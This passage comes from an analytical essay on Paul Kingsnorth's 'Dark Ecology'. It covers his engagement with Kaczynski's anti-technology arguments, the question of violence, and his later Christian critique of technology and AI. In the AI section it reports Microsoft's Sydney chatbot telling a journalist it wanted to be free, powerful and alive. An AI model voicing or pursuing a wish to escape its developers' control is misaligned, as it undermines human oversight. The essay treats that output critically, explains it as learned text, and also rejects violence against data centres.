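Myles Werntz, a theologian at Abilene Christian University, argues in Mere Orthodoxy that Kingsnorth's complaints are almost the same as Kaczynski's, and asks why everyone who shares them doesn't do what Kaczynski did. Werntz is broadly sympathetic to Kingsnorth and is writing about his later essays, but the argument applies equally well to "Dark Ecology". If technology controls every part of life, Werntz reasons, nobody can reason with it or build anything outside it, and there is nothing left to lose. "When there can be no dialogue," he writes, "then only violence can speak." He considers the reply that violence is merely imprudent, which is close to Kingsnorth's own, but doubts that Kaczynski's premises allow that reply.

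Werntz avoids the argument's conclusion by denying that the system is total. If it were, he says, nobody would have any footing from which to rebel, violently or otherwise. For a Christian, technology can change the soul's habits and desires but cannot constrain the soul itself. People can therefore begin to resist by praying and by living in ways that are good for the soul. They may find that they depend on the system less than it depends on them, as a social media company depends on its users. He also thinks Kaczynski wanted the unlimited freedom of wild nature, while Kingsnorth wants a moderate freedom that allows people to live in communities.

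The argument is weakest where it moves from the idea of a total system to violence. If the system had no gaps, violence would fail against it just as peaceful protest would. Kaczynski never thought the system was that strong, since he hoped to break it. The manifesto also says that the revolution "may or may not make use of violence", as Werntz himself points out.

Kingsnorth did not think the machine had taken over everything, and he did not need the idea of a soul to reach that view, either. He was not yet a Christian in 2012, when he wrote that "you can't win a war against the wild within yourself" and ended with an earth "older and harder than the machine that is eating it". These are hopeful remarks more than arguments.

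Kaczynski's four premises do not say that anyone may kill a shopkeeper. To get that far, a person has to believe at least four more things:

- that violence would bring the system down, or at least help to;
- that no less harmful course would do as well;
- that the world after the collapse would be worth what the collapse had cost;
- that it is permissible to kill people for this purpose.

Kingsnorth denies that violence would work, calling the bombs "futile" and a waste of time. Moen gives him some support. A revolution against technology would have to succeed in every country at about the same time, because by Kaczynski's own reasoning any country that kept its machines would gain an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski also insists that no society can predict its own development far ahead, which makes it odd that he expects his revolutionaries to destroy the right things and then give up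 their power.

Kingsnorth is in a more awkward position on whether there is a less harmful course. He agrees with Kaczynski that the usual alternatives, reform and campaigning, have failed. But he thinks the collapse has already begun, and if so, nobody has to cause it. Kaczynski would answer that it should come soon because a later collapse will be worse, an argument Kingsnorth does not discuss.

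Kingsnorth and Kaczynski disagree about what the collapse would be worth more than Kingsnorth seems to realise. Moen noticed that Kaczynski judges the harms of nature and technology by different standards. Kaczynski says hunter-gatherers can bear disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, but he seems to think stoicism doesn't help with the harms of industrial life because they are "imposed". He also gives almost no weight to the benefits of industry, although average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. On these terms, a collapse would destroy nothing good. Moen compares this outlook to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, for whom an escape is worth trying even if it will probably fail.

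Kingsnorth admits that the machine brings benefits, so he has something to lose and a reason to hesitate that Kaczynski lacked. But he doesn't use this to argue against violence.

Kingsnorth says almost nothing about the remaining part of Kaczynski's argument, the permission to kill. He rejects what Kaczynski did and calls withdrawal moral, but he never explains why it was wrong to kill Hugh Scrutton, the owner of a computer store. His fourth answer, that everything has intrinsic value, should cover Scrutton, but he doesn't draw that conclusion, and ecocentrism does not guarantee it. The Orion reader who defended the bombings also claimed to be ecocentric, and reasoned that since humans are one species among many, somebody should cull them as game rangers cull elephants. To rule this out, Kingsnorth would have needed to say something about what people owe to each other, a subject he shows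 little interest in here.

The charge therefore fails in its strong form. Someone can accept all of Kaczynski's premises about technology and consistently refuse to hurt anyone, because the premises do not imply that violence is permissible. But Kingsnorth's reason for refusing, that violence would be futile, is a poor one. It is a prediction, and it gives no reason to refuse to a reader who expects violence to succeed. Even a reader who accepts the prediction may not be deterred if they think there is nothing to lose. Skrbina, setting out Kaczynski's case, calls the odds of success slim and treats that as a reason to hurry. Revenge, a motive Kingsnorth says he sometimes shares, does not depend on success either.

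He could have found a better reason in Kaczynski's own writing. Kaczynski says the development of technology is beyond anyone's control, so it makes little sense to hold the owner of a computer store or an advertising executive responsible for it. Attacking them wouldn't stop it either, since somebody else would soon be doing their jobs. Kaczynski might have appealed to self-defence, as the Orion reader did on nature's behalf. In "Morality and Revolution", an essay in the book Kingsnorth was reading, he counts self-defence and retaliation as part of ordinary fairness. But self-defence normally requires that the person you hurt is threatening someone and that hurting them will stop the threat, and hurting someone for selling computers hardly meets either condition.

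This argument against the killings rests on one of the beliefs that Kingsnorth found so convincing. It would not cover an attack that really could bring down the whole system. To condemn such an attack, Kingsnorth would still need a simple moral rule against killing people who are not attacking anyone, and his view of technology does not prevent him from holding one.

### Does expecting collapse mean accepting mass death?

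Readers on MetaFilter were angrier about the deaths they thought Kingsnorth was accepting than about his interest in Kaczynski. One wrote that the fall to a lower level of civilisation Kingsnorth described meant "the death of billions of people, unimaginable human misery", and that he proposed to turn his back on it and mow fields. That comment received 120 favourites. Another, with 101, said that a planet of seven billion must either live mostly in cities or lose six people in every seven, and that any other plan had to deal with "the logistics of the cull". A comment calling Kingsnorth a potential mass murderer inspired by a terrorist received six. People also use favourites as bookmarks, but the gap is large.

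Hot Air also quoted, from the Times profile, an earlier critic in The Ecologist who had made a milder version of the same charge. He compared the Dark Mountain writers to the diners in Douglas Adams's novel who enjoy a nice steak while they watch the universe end.

The essay does not recommend a collapse or suggest how to hasten one. Kingsnorth says that anyone who feels no despair in such times is "not fully alive". In *I withdraw*, an interview from the previous April, the interviewer, Stephenson (2012), had summed up Kingsnorth's attitude as "Collapse? Sure. Bring it on." That summary does not fit the essay well. Smith later found him speaking of mourning and grief. Expecting deaths is different from wanting them, and someone who believes that a disaster is coming does no wrong by saying so.

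One of Kingsnorth's defenders on MetaFilter said he was only describing his own plans, not prescribing anything. That is true of the five answers, which Kingsnorth says he addressed to himself, but in the passage just before them he tells "you" what would be a waste of your time. He is discouraging other people there, which could do harm if he is wrong about their chances.

The essay largely leaves people out of its picture of collapse, which is a worse problem. When Kingsnorth asks what a person might save from the collapse, he lists "creatures, skills, things, places". He doesn't ask how many people small-scale methods could feed. One Orion reader asked what would happen to those who depend on wheelchairs, hearing aids and certain medicines, a question the essay doesn't answer. Kingsnorth doesn't call for mass death, but he writes about the end of industrial society without examining closely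 who would die as a result.

Whether withdrawal is defensible depends largely on whether effort can still reduce the damage. Kingsnorth moves quickly from saying that nobody can save the world to saying that the usual campaigning is pointless, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Another Orion reader, after more than forty years of conservation work, listed cleaner rivers and coal plants that campaigners had stopped, agreed that this was nowhere near enough, and asked whether that made the work worthless. A campaign that prevents a tenth of a disaster still saves a great many lives. Kingsnorth half accepts this when he suggests blocking a bulldozer to save one wild place, and he could have applied the same reasoning to saving people.

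### Have such ideas led anyone to violence?

No one is known to have turned violent because of "Dark Ecology". Kaczynski's own writings have been linked to violence, though it is hard to tell what part they played in it.

Journalists and scholars have mostly studied individual admirers. Richardson's *The Unlikely New Generation of Unabomber Acolytes*, a report for New York Magazine, opens with John Jacobi, who spoke in tongues as a child in a Pentecostal church. When he was five, child-welfare workers in Alabama judged the home he shared with his mother and a drug dealer unsuitable. A life like that might lead a person towards many kinds of radical ideas. A reporter looking for Kaczynski's disciples will also miss the far larger number of people who read the manifesto, thought some of it was good and did not become followers.

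Breivik copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own before his attack. But his reasons for killing had little to do with technology. He took mainly the passages about the psychology of leftists, and changed the wording to suit his hatred of multiculturalism.

Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health-insurance executive in December 2024, had given Kaczynski's manifesto four stars on Goodreads that January. He wrote that Kaczynski was rightly imprisoned but was better understood as an extreme political revolutionary than as a madman. In notebook entries that prosecutors later made public, he complained that Kaczynski had killed indiscriminately and so made his own ideas look monstrous. These writings show that he had read Kaczynski and thought about his methods, but not that the manifesto made him violent, and the case concerned medical insurance rather than technology.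 If the prosecutors are right about him, though, his case is a warning to anyone who objects mostly to the Unabomber's tactics, because a person with that objection can still go on to kill more selectively.

In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, found violent hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and ecofascists, who disagree about nearly everything else. That suggests that people with very different politics can come to dislike technology, and that the willingness to kill may come from something else. A collection of notorious cases cannot show that the ideas cause violence. Researchers would have to compare people who adopted the ideas with similar people who did not.

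The Mexican group Individualists Tending to the Wild is the most direct test of Kingsnorth's position. It began claiming responsibility for attacks in 2011, and its early statements borrowed heavily from Kaczynski. It later dropped his hope of revolution and declared that nobody could bring the system down. Like Kingsnorth, its members now believed that violence would not work, but they did not see this as a reason to stop and went on claiming attacks.

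## From the essay to Kingsnorth's case against the Machine and AI

Kingsnorth's own loss of faith in politics led him instead to religion, and in January 2021 he joined the Romanian Orthodox Church. In September 2025 he published *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*, a bestseller that describes modern technology as a spiritual enemy. Most of its account of how technology grows was already in "Dark Ecology", but he has changed his mind about why it grows and what people should do about it.

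### The machine with a small m

In the Orion essay, Kingsnorth writes "the machine" with a small m and never defines it. He blames "the march of the machine" for the loss of small shops and family farms. He also quotes a poem by R. S. Thomas, a Welsh clergyman, in which a machine appears, singing to itself about money, and the villages are like flies for it to suck empty. God sheds a tear and says "Enough, enough", but the machine looks at him and goes on singing. Kingsnorth doesn't comment on God's part in the poem, and in 2012 he seems to have quoted it mainly for its images of money and the villages.

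No text shows that he got this idea from Kaczynski. The essay names Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford, Ivan Illich, D. H. Lawrence and C. S. Lewis among earlier critics, and Kaczynski's arguments were already familiar to him. He had also chosen withdrawal before he read Kaczynski. According to The Nation's *Paul Kingsnorth's England*, he announced "I withdraw from the campaigning and the marching" in the first issue of the Dark Mountain journal in 2010.

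Kingsnorth's position had changed little by the 2017 collection, and in print, at least, he was still an ecocentrist. Graywolf Press presented dark ecology as a rejection of the belief that technology can save us. Berry quoted Kingsnorth's dismissal of sustainability as "an entirely human-centered piece of politicking".

### From Zen to the River Shannon

A few months before Orion published the essay, Kingsnorth spent his fortieth birthday on a week-long Zen retreat in the Welsh mountains. *The Cross and the Machine*, which he wrote for the magazine First Things in July 2021, describes what followed. He practised Zen for five or six years but felt that it "lacked love" and that he wanted something to worship. He joined a coven of Wiccans, modern pagan witches, and became a priest of their goddess and horned god. Then he dreamed of Jesus. Later, at a concert at his son's music school, he felt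 an enormous love for everyone in the room and knew that he had become a Christian. He was baptised in the River Shannon in January 2021.

He says there is no point in arguing with him about this, but he also offers an argument. He had come to see climate change and mass extinction as signs of "a deep spiritual malaise", which politics and technology could not cure. He reasons that the ecological crisis is a failure to accept limits, as E. F. Schumacher and other early greens had taught. He suspects that every lasting culture understands the need for limits, and he says that every living culture has had a spiritual core. Modern culture rejects both, he argues, so its crisis is spiritual.

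This fits badly with the history in "Dark Ecology", where the first people to fall into a progress trap were Stone Age hunters who killed off their own game. Modern unbelief did not cause that. The later book has the trouble start long before modern unbelief, which eases this problem but causes another. In Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?*, the reviewer traces Kingsnorth's account back through Egypt to the expulsion from Eden, complains that it is "as if man is destined to create the Machine", and wonders whether that is a Christian view at all.

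It is hard to say how sharp the change was. A reviewer for Mere Orthodoxy greeted the conversion "with joy but not surprise", because Kingsnorth had long treated the West's crises as symptoms of a spiritual one. Signs of this appear in 2012, when he called withdrawal an ancient spiritual tradition and took a monastery librarian as a model. But his main explanation then was about food and population, and he thought Christianity, with its command to subdue the earth, was part of the problem.

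The conversion reversed his view of freedom more clearly. In 2012 he wrote that people should most value "autonomy. Freedom. Control." In 2021 he wrote that doing as one likes is slavery to the passions, and that true freedom is "to give up your will and follow God's". Kaczynski, for whom freedom meant control over one's own survival, would probably have seen this as another kind of surrender.

### What the Machine is

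Kingsnorth started a Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule, in 2021, and its essays became the basis of *Against the Machine*. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* quotes him describing the official response to the pandemic as "pure technique, all the way down", using Ellul's term "technique".

Kingsnorth's fullest definition of the Machine, in Word on Fire's *Modernity and the Machine*, is an "intersection of money power, state power and increasingly coercive and manipulative technologies", which together make up a war "against roots and against limits". To finish, it must destroy or remake settled communities, wild nature, human freedom and faith. Elsewhere in the book he calls it "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". In an interview about the book, Cherwell's *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth*, he described a "technological, cultural, political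 matrix" that has been growing for at least 300 years.

Kingsnorth sometimes uses "the Machine" to mean an alliance of banks, governments and technology companies, and sometimes to mean a tendency within people themselves. Voters could in principle break up the alliance but not the tendency, so the second meaning makes reform look more hopeless.

Kingsnorth told Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, that "the Machine" is "not my phrase." He cited Mumford, an American historian of technology who thought the first machine was the mass of labourers who built the pyramids.

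Much of the 2012 essay reappears in the book and in his interviews about it. In an interview with Cherwell, he again used the Green Revolution to explain the ratchet, which he said left "millions more mouths to feed" and no way back to gentler farming. He still distrusts reform, and says the Machine absorbs both the left and the right. He still recommends withdrawal and refuges, though he now talks about rebuilding small cultures around people, place, prayer and the past. He calls this "reactionary radicalism", a term he takes from the sociologist Craig Calhoun. It describes people such as the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed factory machines to defend their way of life but also wanted to improve it.

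In 2012 Kingsnorth's list of things worth saving was "creatures, skills, things, places". He has since added prayer and no longer lists creatures separately. His account of the cause has changed too. A review from Western Kentucky University, *'Against the Machine' should be discussed everywhere* (2025), quotes him as saying that the West's upheavals have "historical, technological and ultimately spiritual roots".

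He has also become more cheerful about collapse. In 2012 he thought that anyone who felt no despair was not fully alive. He has since told Sayers that the old culture has already crumbled, which "gives you the freedom to start again". He also said that for a Christian even the coming of the Antichrist is good news, because everything gets sorted out afterwards.

### What he thinks AI is

"Dark Ecology" contains almost nothing about AI, although Kingsnorth predicted in it that advanced technologies would "challenge our sense of what it means to be human". He set out his view of AI in a long Substack essay in 2023. The Free Press published a shorter version that July as a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had argued that AI would save the world.

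Early in the essay, Kingsnorth describes a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot, Sydney, told a journalist that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. The exchange gave Kingsnorth the impression of "some being struggling to be born". He finds a hint of why people are building such things in the work of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who saw every tool as an extension of some human power, as a club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. McLuhan thought electronic technology extends the nervous system and eventually consciousness.

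Kingsnorth then asks whether the being struggling to be born might be more than a metaphor. Several technologists have said they are building God, and some developers told the journalist Ezra Klein they felt a duty to "usher" a new intelligence into the world. The Austrian mystic Rudolf Steiner predicted in 1919 that Ahriman, a cold spirit of matter and calculation, would take physical form in the third millennium. In 1986 a computer scientist named David Black suggested that computers would be Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth says he doesn't accept Steiner's theology, but his own conclusion, that the machines are "a body whose mind is in the process of developing", is close to Black's.

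Kingsnorth repeated that passage in the book. When Sayers asked about it, he stood by it but said that he did not know what the mind was and was not sure people could create one. He called his view "a kind of a feeling" and said he was not trying to prove anything.

It would be hard to prove from this evidence. Sydney had learned to write from human texts, which include many stories about machines that long to be free, so it could produce such lines whether or not it longed for anything. Engineers' claims to be building God show their ambition, and perhaps their vanity, but tell us little about what they have built. Kingsnorth also says that over half of AI developers see at least a ten per cent chance of human extinction. That figure comes from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which fewer than 200 people answered the question. His prediction that AI would improve faster than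 laws and customs could adapt has held up much better.

### Why he expects regulation to fail

In early 2023 thousands of people, many of them in the industry, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Kingsnorth wrote that the moratorium had not happened "and it never will". He reasoned that the developers were frightened but carried on anyway, and that the law will always be behind because AI can help to make stronger AI. In 2025 he added that if one group stopped, another would build the same thing, and that there is no "central computer that you can just hit with a pickaxe".

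The last reason is weak. The most capable systems have depended on very large data centres and on chips that only a few companies can make. That makes AI easier to control than the car or the plough, if governments agree to. The point about rivals is much stronger, and Kaczynski had made it in the manifesto.

Kingsnorth told Cherwell that AI is a perfect example of a progress trap, but he also asked, "What's the problem it's trying to solve? Nobody seems to know." These remarks conflict because the ratchet depends on each technology repairing damage done by an earlier one. If AI repairs nothing, the ratchet can't explain why anyone is building it.

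This may be why he needs a religious explanation for AI when he did not need one for fertiliser. He thinks people are building it because they want to be gods, as in Genesis. He mentions "economic growth and efficiency" only to ask what the real reason is, and never shows that money and fear of rivals are not enough to explain it. He would have a better case if he admitted that AI is useful. People use it to write software, translate and do mathematics, and the more they rely on it, the harder it will be to give up. This is Kaczynski's argument about dependence, and it does not depend on anything supernatural.

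### Technological ascesis

Kingsnorth recommends what he calls technological ascesis, after the Greek word for the self-discipline of Christian monks and hermits. In the milder form, people decide which technologies they will refuse and stick to that. He refuses smartphones, QR codes, digital "health passports" and state digital currencies, and turns his computer off at weekends. In the strict form, people take a hammer to their phones, sell their laptops and join others who live offline. He told Sayers he will never use an AI. He advises students to delete their social media accounts and learn a practical trade.

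Little of this is new except the religious framework. He had given up smartphones by 2012, and had told himself to do physical work and refuse to help the machine advance. But he now doubts that moderation is enough. If people are helping to build their own replacement by living online, he writes, slowing the process down will hardly be enough.

He has also seen how easily the discipline fails. In *The Neon God*, a Substack essay from 2023, he recalls visiting Mount Athos, the Greek peninsula where Orthodox monks have lived for a thousand years. He was astonished when one of them pulled a smartphone out of his robes. "If even they can't make a stand," he wondered, "who possibly could?" He has no answer except that each person must decide where to draw the line. That may protect a person's soul, which is now his main concern, but it will do very little to stop AI.

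### What became of Kaczynski

The Free Press essay opens: "The internet and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race." Kaczynski's manifesto opens with the same sentence about the Industrial Revolution (Christ, 2021, *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber*). Kingsnorth had read the manifesto, and by 2023 its first line was also a popular internet joke, so the echo is almost certainly deliberate. He doesn't name Kaczynski, though, and one reader of The Free Press was surprised that he didn't mention "Uncle Ted".

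Kingsnorth seems to have stopped citing Kaczynski as an authority. The Ecological Citizen's *Opposing the machine* gives the main sources of *Against the Machine* as Ellul, Mumford, Oswald Spengler, Alasdair MacIntyre, James C. Scott, Christopher Lasch and Iain McGilchrist. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Book Review* adds Simone Weil and others. Neither includes Kaczynski, though Kingsnorth may still mention him somewhere in years of newsletters. Of the writers listed, he had already named Ellul and Mumford in 2012.

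He did bring up Kaczynski in the Sayers interview, when he called Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski" because, as he saw it, Yudkowsky wanted to bomb data centres. This is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had called for an international ban that governments would enforce, with air strikes if necessary. Kaczynski acted alone and wanted to bring organised society down. Kingsnorth was referring here to Kaczynski's willingness to bomb things, not to the argument he had been unable to answer in 2012.

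The same interview partly fills a gap in "Dark Ecology", where Kingsnorth never explained why killing Hugh Scrutton was wrong. He told Sayers that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, except that someone would build more. But he also said it is acceptable to destroy a technology that destroys life "if you're not harming people". He now has a rule that would have protected Scrutton, and his reason for it is religious. He says Christ commands people to love their neighbour, and that everyone is their neighbour.

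The rule is still loose. Kingsnorth called it Gandhian, though Gandhi disapproved of sabotage. When Kingsnorth asked himself whether to bomb data centres or read McGilchrist, he replied, "Probably both, but I don't know." He may have been half joking, but it is strange to be unsure about bombing places where people work and on which hospitals rely.

Other people still compare Kingsnorth to Kaczynski. A reviewer in The Spectator called him "a mix between Frodo Baggins and Ted Kaczynski". Kingsnorth evidently doesn't mind, because the line appears on the *What People Say* page of his website.

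### The critics of the book

Charles Carman, the New Atlantis reviewer, finds some of Kingsnorth's grand claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He asks who is free of the Machine if ambition and the desire for control are signs of it. He also says that Kingsnorth hides his disagreements with his sources. For example, Kingsnorth attacks reason and science using the psychiatrist McGilchrist's argument that the modern West relies too much on the analytic left hemisphere of the brain. But McGilchrist also says that the left hemisphere helped to create civilisation and that people would be fools to give up its gifts.

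Carman is still half persuaded. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie story who suspects that someone is slowly poisoning her, and whom the detective believes too late. The comparison gives a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but people would still need to know what to avoid. Some of the prophecies Kingsnorth relies on are more than a century old, and Mark Cocker asks in The Spectator Australia how long people must wait before they can judge them.

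Kingsnorth told Cherwell that the book looks incoherent only to "a tribal thinker" who wants to know whether he is on the left or the right. That answers a complaint about his politics but not Carman's, because coherent ideas can still be impossible to test.

Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, likes Kingsnorth's writing but says that his way of thinking gives no way to distinguish a cochlear implant from a Neuralink chip. She points to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it. The Ecological Citizen's reviewer similarly asks when Kingsnorth plans to give up antibiotics and anaesthesia. Kingsnorth grants that modernity has produced good and useful things, but his test for a technology in 2023 was whether it served "God or His adversary", which is hard to apply to a hearing aid. Dee prefers Illich's question, whether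 a tool serves people or makes them serve it. Kingsnorth had relied on Illich in 2012, and Illich's idea of the convivial tool gave him a much clearer test than the one he uses now.

City Journal's reviewer points out that Kingsnorth has a laptop and takes his family on intercontinental holidays. Kingsnorth usually replies that nobody can escape the Machine, and that he would have no career if he didn't write online. This reply is reasonable, since a person can criticise a system he can't leave, but it doesn't explain the holidays, which are presumably optional.

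The criticism most relevant to "Dark Ecology" concerns nature. Cocker finds the living world "curiously absent" from the book, apart from an attack on the environmental writer George Monbiot, and wonders whether the "recovering environmentalist" has now fully recovered. In April 2026 The Ecological Citizen's reviewer, who shares much of Kingsnorth's hostility to modernity, wrote that the book is not ecocentric because it is about the unmaking of humanity. The reviewer considers Kingsnorth's theism a wrong turn and thinks the world is already enchanted and needs no God to make it so. The reviewer also thinks that calling AI the Antichrist doesn't help anyone understand it.

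Kingsnorth still cares about nature. He told Cherwell that there is "something inherently sacrilegious" about destroying a rainforest, whatever the practical arguments. But he also said that people should leave wild places intact "because of how good it is for your soul", which is a benefit to people, though not the kind Peter Kareiva had in mind. His next book is to be a collection of stories about Christian saints who lived in the wilderness.
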